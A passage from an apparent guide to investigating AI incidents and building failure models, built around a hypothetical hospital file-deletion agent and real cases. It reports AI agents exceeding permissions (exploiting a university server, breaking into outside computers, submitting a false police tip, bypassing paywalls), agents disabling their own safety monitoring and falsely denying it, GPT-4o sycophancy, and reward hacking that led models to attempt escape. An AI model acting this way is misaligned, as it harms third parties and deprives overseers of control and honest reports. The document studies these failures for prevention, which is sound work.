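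Agents that change things are harder to test, because letting an untested agent delete real files could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer service agents with imitation tools, which return plausible answers but change nothing. The tests run quickly and have caught real faults, but they don't cover lasting changes or side effects. The hospital group mainly needs to test lasting changes, so it would have to use a copy of the archive, with doctors asking for old scans.

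### Safeguards that fail together

How much extra safeguards reduce the chance of a failure depends on whether they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection.

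Even a small shared weakness can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that each of the ten safeguards fails 10% of the time, and that one in 20 of each safeguard's failures has a cause that defeats all ten. That cause alone makes them all fail in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases, which is 50 million times as often as if their failures were independent. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate. The team would do better to find the shared cause or add a safeguard that isn't vulnerable to it.

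Dung and Mai analyzed which of seven conditions could cause each of seven AI safety methods to fail. Three methods need few extra resources and are easy to add to current models: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. By their analysis, these three could all fail under the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalizes incorrectly to new situations.

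These judgements are theoretical, and the authors call them exploratory. No experiment measured how often the methods fail together. The analysis is also inconsistent about one method, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The summary table shows no weakness to deception or collusion for this method, but the authors concede in the text that it may be prone to both. The count of shared weaknesses is therefore less reliable than the general argument. Someone assessing a set of safeguards can still use the same kind of table, with a row for each safeguard and a column for each cause of failure. In the hospital group's table, the approving manager and the second agent would both fail in the column "believes that unopened files are unneeded".

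### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective, but had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

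According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments that would separate the effects of the changes.

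The update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
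| Experienced staff who talked to the model | Whether its behaviour seemed helpful and appropriate | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were working on related problems. The expert testers didn't name it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

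A larger user trial would probably not have helped. Suppose that users approve of 80% of flattering answers and 70% of candid ones. The flattering model would score higher in a trial with 1,000 people, and a trial with a million would only make that result more certain. Approval was used as a proxy for helpfulness, and flattery raised approval. The rule of three does not help in such a case, since a test can record no failures simply because nobody is counting that kind of failure.

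A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were weak evidence about how often the model would do harm, but they were the only relevant evidence. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If even one in 10,000 of them was in a state in which encouragement was dangerous, that would be 50,000 people.

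By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed how it approves updates. It undertook to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good;
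- add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release;
- give more weight to staff who try out the model;
- let volunteers test some updates early;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

The first change deals most directly with the decision that went wrong. The new tests would catch the same failure if it recurred, but they cover a problem OpenAI already knows about. Early trials with volunteers could reveal others, though people who volunteer to test software may not resemble those who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis. OpenAI did not say how many testers have to object, or how strongly, before it stops a release.

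## Investigating incidents and revising the model

After an incident, investigators first establish what happened and in what order. They look for the cause afterwards, because an early theory tends to decide which facts people notice. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital group for an early scan of a 14-year-old's spine, and the archive doesn't have it. The investigators could reconstruct these events:

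| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2018 | The hospital scans the girl's spine | Scan register |
| 11 June 2018 | A doctor opens the scan for the last time | Archive log |
| 2 February 2026 | The records staff switch on the 24-month rule | Change record |
| 9 February 2026 | The agent proposes 4,000 files for deletion, including the scan; a manager approves them all within two minutes | Agent's log and approval log |
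| 17 September 2026 | The doctor asks for the scan | Request form |

The last column separates records from inferences. The logs show that the manager took two minutes, but the claim that the manager didn't read the list is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Investigators should also keep the exact version of the AI model, its instructions and its settings, because an update may make the behaviour impossible to reproduce.

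Because this failure is systematic, one reported case usually means there are others. The hospital group can search the log for every child's scan the agent deleted and warn the families before a doctor needs the scans.

Such searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which record what its Claude models read and did during cybersecurity tests. The company found three incidents in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's computers. But the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set containing a fourth incident, by then seven months old. For a second search, Anthropic collected 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. This search found the same four incidents and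 no others as serious.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check on a search, but there are only four of them. If a search finds each incident with probability *r*, it finds all four with probability *r*⁴, which is still 5% when *r* is 0.47. A search that misses half the incidents could therefore have produced this result. Claude may also miss the same things when reading a transcript that it missed during the test.

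### Which part of the failure model was wrong?

With the sequence established, the investigators compare it with the failure model and ask whether the goal was wrong, a fact was missing or an effect went untraced. Three incidents at the hospital group would give three different answers:

| Incident | What was wrong | Change to the failure model |
|---|---|---|
| A patient suing over an old operation finds that the agent deleted her file | The goal covered only records needed for care | Add legal claims to the goal, and name the legal department as the holder of that goal |
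| A doctor can't find a child's early scan | The designers didn't know that doctors need such scans years later | Record the fact, and correct the assumption behind the 24-month rule |
| The group moves old files to slower storage, and an emergency doctor waits three hours for one | The designers knew about the delay but hadn't followed it to the emergency department | Extend the chain of effects to emergency patients, and keep their files on fast storage |

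One incident can require all three changes. It makes sense to check the goal first, because correcting a fact helps little if the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

When a fact was missing, the investigators should also find out who had it. If the radiologists knew about the scans, the team needs to change whom it consults, or it will miss similar facts again. If someone had warned the designers and they went ahead, the loss was a known harm. Investigators can settle this only if the team kept dated copies of earlier versions of the model, because after an incident people easily believe that they saw it coming.

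Sometimes the old version of the model predicted the failure correctly and nobody acted on it. In that case, the existing line needs a person responsible for it and a date, because adding another line won't help.

A correction should also cover more than the case that prompted it. Children's scans are only one exception to the assumption behind the 24-month rule. The team could ask every department which files it needs after long gaps, and might learn that surgeons look up the serial numbers of old implants when a manufacturer recalls them.

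The team can check the repair by running the corrected agent on a copy of the archive as it stood on 9 February and seeing whether it leaves the scan alone. The team can then keep this case as a permanent test. *How we measure alignment* describes the same practice at OpenAI. When the company identifies a failure in a model, it often builds a fixed set of tasks and runs them on later models to see whether the problem returns. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models include checks for whether agents get around restrictions, hide obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. Such a collection grows after each incident, as OpenAI's did after the GPT-4o update.

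### Causes inferred from outside

The hospital group can read its own logs, but people who study other companies' incidents usually have only news reports, which seldom give a technical cause. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor proposed the Goals, Methods and Failure Causes (GMF) taxonomy for working with such reports. It labels each case in the AI Incident Database by what the system was for, how it was built and which technical faults may have led to the harm. CSET's harm mechanisms describe how the harm came about but include little about the technology.

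An analyst starts with the label that is easiest to establish and uses it to infer the others. In one incident, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The reports show that the system's goal was translation.
2. The analyst looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. In one, Google Translate had paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
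3. From the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge, the analyst infers the method. Here the reports mention that Facebook had switched to neural networks.
4. The analyst looks up incidents that share the method and infers the likely causes. For this case they were limited training data, since Arabic has many dialects, and bias in the patterns of the text that the model learned from.

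Each label also has a level of certainty. "Known" means the analyst is nearly certain that the label applies, and "potential" means it is more likely than not to apply. The analyst links every label to a passage in the reports and explains the choice, so that others can challenge it.

Pittaras and McGregor had researchers and engineers apply the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. The analysts assigned each incident an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Of all the labels, 49% were "known" and 51% "potential". Goals are nearly always known, so the methods and causes were less certain than this overall split suggests. If every goal label was "known", about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were "potential".

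The scheme risks repeating mistakes, because an analyst's wrong guess about one translation system makes the same guess more likely for the next. It also leaves out much of what a failure model needs. "Translation" describes the system's function but not whom it was for or how accurate it had to be, and the technical causes don't include the police officers who acted on a machine translation. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add views from ethics, governance and the study of human factors. The scheme's two levels of certainty are worth using unchanged. In the hospital group's failure model, the deletion would be "known" and the manager's reason for approving it "potential".

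### Do documented risks match real incidents?

Incidents also provide a check on what developers wrote before anything went wrong. Many developers describe a model's uses and risks in a short document called a model card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected all the cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Most contained nothing about risk:

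| | Number |
|---|---|
| Model cards | 461,181 |
| Cards with a section on risks | 64,116 |
| Cards whose section contained actual information | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing copied sections | 2,672 |

Only about 2% of the cards described any risk. In most of the empty sections, developers had not answered the template's request for information. The share of cards with a risk section had also fallen, from 17% in 2022 to 14%.

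The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk and sort them into seven categories. They then sorted 869 cases from the AI Incident Database in the same way:

| Category | Share of risks in model cards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
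| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap concerns malicious use, which belongs in a threat model. Without that category, discrimination makes up 46% of the documented risks and 35% of the incidents, while system failures make up 39% of the risks and 31% of the incidents. The developers' attention to unintended harm then looks reasonable, although they wrote too little about misinformation and privacy. Academic researchers had different priorities, with social, economic and environmental harms making up 18% of the risks in their publications. Rao and colleagues consider this forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and rarely make the news.

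These figures compare proportions and don't show whether a particular model's card predicted that model's failures. The mentions include copies, so a widely copied paragraph counts many times. GPT-4o's categories matched a human's for only 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

The wording of the cards is a more serious problem than the proportions. Entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion" are true of every model, so they don't help anyone prevent a failure. A user who reads that a model does badly on texts longer than 128 tokens (words or parts of words) knows what to test. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry specify at least the situation in which harm might occur. Specific entries matter most to developers who build products on other people's models. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of these developers and surveyed 86 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the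 Downstream Developer*. They found that the developers were well aware of possible failures but often did too little about them when choosing a model, and that poor documentation was one of the obstacles.

American listed companies have a stronger reason to write risks down, since they can be liable for misleading investors about them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risk sections of companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, and had Claude models sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event:

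| When did a filing mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Coverage depended on who was harmed. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors of that type of risk when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60% to 80%, but no filing mentioned this risk before or afterwards.

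Companies that list many risks in their filings will match some incidents by chance. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, an earlier filing would have included the right risk for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain the neglect of harms to society.

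The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely improved their description of a risk after an incident. In the 845 cases where the company had already disclosed the risk, 45% of the relevant passages stayed the same after the incident and 44% changed without adding anything about the risk. Fewer than 3% were revised to name the product, feature or harm involved.

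The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so engineers may have known about a risk that their company didn't disclose. The matching was also generous, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. A team reviewing its own failure model should apply a stricter test, checking whether the model named the behaviour, the conditions and the people harmed. It should also record why whenever an incident leads to no change. Companies that only used somebody else's AI had disclosed the risk in advance for 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system, which suggests that organisations like the hospital group are furthest behind.

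### Agents that break their instructions

When an agent takes an action that its designers explicitly prohibited, the designers had foreseen the action but lacked some fact about the agent itself. Investigators may not be able to identify that fact.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes such cases alongside others in which the rules were less clear. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises several:

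| Situation | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool returned an error to Claude Mythos Preview | It used a flaw in the software to run commands on the university's server and complete its calculations |
| An unreleased model was practising on a copy of a government form | It submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fill in forms and stop before the final submission | It submitted several, expecting another confirmation page |
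| Claude Mythos 5 wanted public data that was available only for a fee | It got the data without paying |

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete a task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). The company considers the effects minimal, has notified the government agencies involved and is changing its training. The term describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it, and it fits some cases badly. For example, Haiku 4.5 expected one more page when it submitted the forms, so it wasn't working around a restriction.

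The best-known case fits even less well. Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model used the page's form to write that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

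Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip; the police system marks it as spam, and no investigator receives it |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip, stops the automated tests and adds a check to future ones |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
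| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic thought, based on the transcript, that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view. The police objected to fabricated information that appeared to come from a witness, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The three questions help to analyse the tip. The goal of having the model practise on web pages was harmless. The designers had apparently not considered that a random page might contain a form read by the police, and nobody had thought through how a made-up submission might affect the victim's family or a detective who acted on it. Practising on copies of web pages would have prevented the harm whatever the model wrote.

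Reporting laws would not have shortened the delay much. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). These deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, but the tip had already gone unnoticed for 72 days. Even if the laws covered so small an incident, only better monitoring would have shortened those 72 days.

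OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

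On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

### Three explanations

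An agent that breaks a rule may have misread its instructions or its situation. It may have learned in training to finish tasks whatever the obstacle. Or it may be pursuing an aim of its own. Each cause needs a different fix, and the companies' incidents contain evidence for the first two.

Misreading contributed to Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents. The company had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the system connected, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. In the January 2026 incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was supposed to attack, which made its task impossible. It tried to end the task eight times but had no way to do so. It then came across an outside organisation's computer and broke into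 it.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how Anthropic investigated what the model had believed. The possibility that the computer belonged to an unrelated party appeared in only 1% of passages in the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79% of the time that the computer was a target built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that it was a real machine but part of the exercise. Both results suggest a sincere mistake. The eight attempts to stop are also evidence against a drive to finish regardless of the consequences, at least in this case.

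Anthropic thinks misreading is only part of the explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames a failure of Anthropic's own security and two faults in the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In motivated reasoning, a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep its original belief. Such a model does misread its situation, but in a way that lets it continue its work.

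Investigators can test for this by checking how often the misreadings favour continuing rather than stopping. Innocent misreadings should sometimes make an agent too cautious. If both directions were equally likely, the chance that at least nine out of ten misreadings favoured continuing would be about 1%. The ten cases have to come from a random sample of all runs, because an agent that stops too early rarely causes an incident. A sample of incidents would therefore contain mostly misreadings that favoured continuing, even if both kinds were equally common.

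The second explanation has experimental support. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning in many artificial settings, and some of these reward a model for cheating. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of the settings it was using. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 settings that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and change its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to a comparable degree.

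This shows that rewarded cheating can produce the behaviour, much as cheating spread to other tasks in the earlier work on emergent misalignment. It doesn't show that cheating caused the real incidents, because the experiment used a high concentration of faulty tasks, while ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones. Anthropic says that reward hacking isn't the only possible cause.

Anthropic calls the third explanation "agentic misalignment", meaning that a model "pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions". The model might want to protect another AI model or influence the result of an evaluation. Neither company concluded that this explained the incidents described here, but OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for its two monitoring cases, so it remains possible there.

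The explanations predict different results if investigators change one thing at a time and run the agent again in a closed copy of the setting:

| Change | It misread | It learned to finish | It has its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule and the facts unmistakably | Violations mostly stop | They continue when the rule blocks the task | They continue when they serve the aim |
| Make the task possible within the rules | Violations may continue | They mostly stop | They continue when they serve the aim |
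| Give full credit for reporting that the task can't be done | Little change | Fewer violations, at least after retraining | Little change |
| Assign different tasks | Violations follow the unclear wording | Each violation helps with the assigned task | Violations on different tasks lead to the same result |
| Let the agent believe that nobody is watching | Little change | Little change, unless training penalised getting caught | More violations |

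In the university case, for instance, investigators could repair the analysis tool. If the model then did its calculations without touching the rest of the server, that would favour the second explanation. For the false tip, they could add "submit no forms" to the instructions.

A model's explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than the actions themselves. A model questioned weeks later may make up a plausible explanation, and one with a hidden aim would have reason to lie. The false denial in OpenAI's case is hard to explain as the result of a misreading, but models also make false claims about their past actions without any intent to deceive.

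An agent may treat a test that repeats an incident differently from real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, which contradicts the common fear that models behave well only when they recognise a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved the results considerably if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. An investigator should therefore repeat an incident under several descriptions of the task, since a single replay may mostly reflect the agent's guess about the test's purpose. The tests remain useful for comparing models, because those that scored better also tended to behave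 better in real use.

### Reward-seeking, mistakes and misalignment

A habit of finishing tasks can be hard to distinguish from an aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied one possible aim, which is to please the grader that scores a model's work during reinforcement learning. A model with this aim will usually behave like one that aims to do what its developers ask, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

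The researchers therefore separated the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often. Reinforcement learning can thus teach a model to act on its beliefs about what earns reward, not just to repeat actions that worked before. The study covers one training run, and the researchers planted the beliefs, so it doesn't show how often a released model puts a grader's wishes above its users'. The same method could help investigate incidents. If an agent broke rules when it believed its grader checked only the result, but kept them when it believed its grader punished violations, that would be evidence of reward-seeking.

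*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a different distinction. It calls it a mistake when an AI system causes harm unknowingly, and misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. For example, an agent running a power grid would be making a mistake if it overloaded a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. If it knew this and overloaded the line anyway, against its developers' wishes, that would be misalignment.

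This distinction separates misreading from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other. An agent that recognises a restriction and works around it to finish its assigned task is misaligned by this definition, even if it has no further aim. The false tip would count as a mistake if the model really believed the form was an exercise. Motivated reasoning falls between the categories, since a model that explains away the evidence of harm neither clearly knows about the harm nor is innocently unaware of it.

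### When to treat the system as an attacker

An agent with a goal of its own could adapt to repairs as an outside attacker does, so a failure model would no longer be enough. The agent could behave well in tests, wait for a gap in supervision and look for another route once the hospital group's staff had closed the first. The analyst would also need a threat model that sets out the agent's possible goals, what it knows about the safeguards and what it can do.

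Delaney and colleagues offer a structure for this in their guide to reporting the risks of AI models that companies use internally. They treat an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative much as they treat a disloyal employee, and ask developers for evidence of means, motive and opportunity. Means are the model's capabilities. Evidence of motive includes reward hacking incidents and the results of tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and how well people monitor it. The guide does not cover unintentional failures, such as writing incorrect code when a task is beyond the model's ability, so a company using only this guide would still need a failure model.

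Investigators usually have to choose safeguards before they know the cause. The case for assuming an attacker at this stage rests on unequal costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has an aim of its own, *L* the extra loss if it does and nobody restricts it, and *C* the cost of the restrictions. Restricting the agent pays if

*p* · *L* > *C*

If the possible loss is £2 million and restrictions cost £20,000, the restrictions are worth their cost whenever *p* is above 1%. Nobody can estimate *p* to within a percentage point, but strict limits on permissions also help if the agent merely misread something, which strengthens the case for them. Companies already act this way. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and in October it cut off internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring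 catches such behaviour.

The argument against assuming that an agent went rogue is that the assumption can misdirect the investigation. If the designers forgot to forbid form submissions, monitoring the agent more closely won't fix the instructions. Talk of a rogue agent also draws attention away from the people who mistakenly connected a test to the internet. And the assumption is hard to give up, because investigators can always take a test that finds nothing wrong as a sign that the agent is hiding something.

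These objections concern the diagnosis more than the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes safeguards that fit several explanations. Anthropic now blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, which would help whatever the agent's motive. It also requires outside testers to confirm whether a task is possible, which addresses the kind of dead end that Opus 4.6 met. A team can likewise restrict an agent as if it were an attacker while investigating the incident as an ordinary failure.

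The argument for restricting an agent before finding the cause is strongest when the agent has interfered with its own monitoring, as in OpenAI's two cases, because investigators need the monitoring records. If something similar happened at the hospital group, the staff should immediately withdraw the agent's right to delete files and store its logs where it can't change them. They could let it sort files again after it had passed tests with corrected instructions. The storage system should still block permanent deletion, since an agent with its own aim could pass the same tests.
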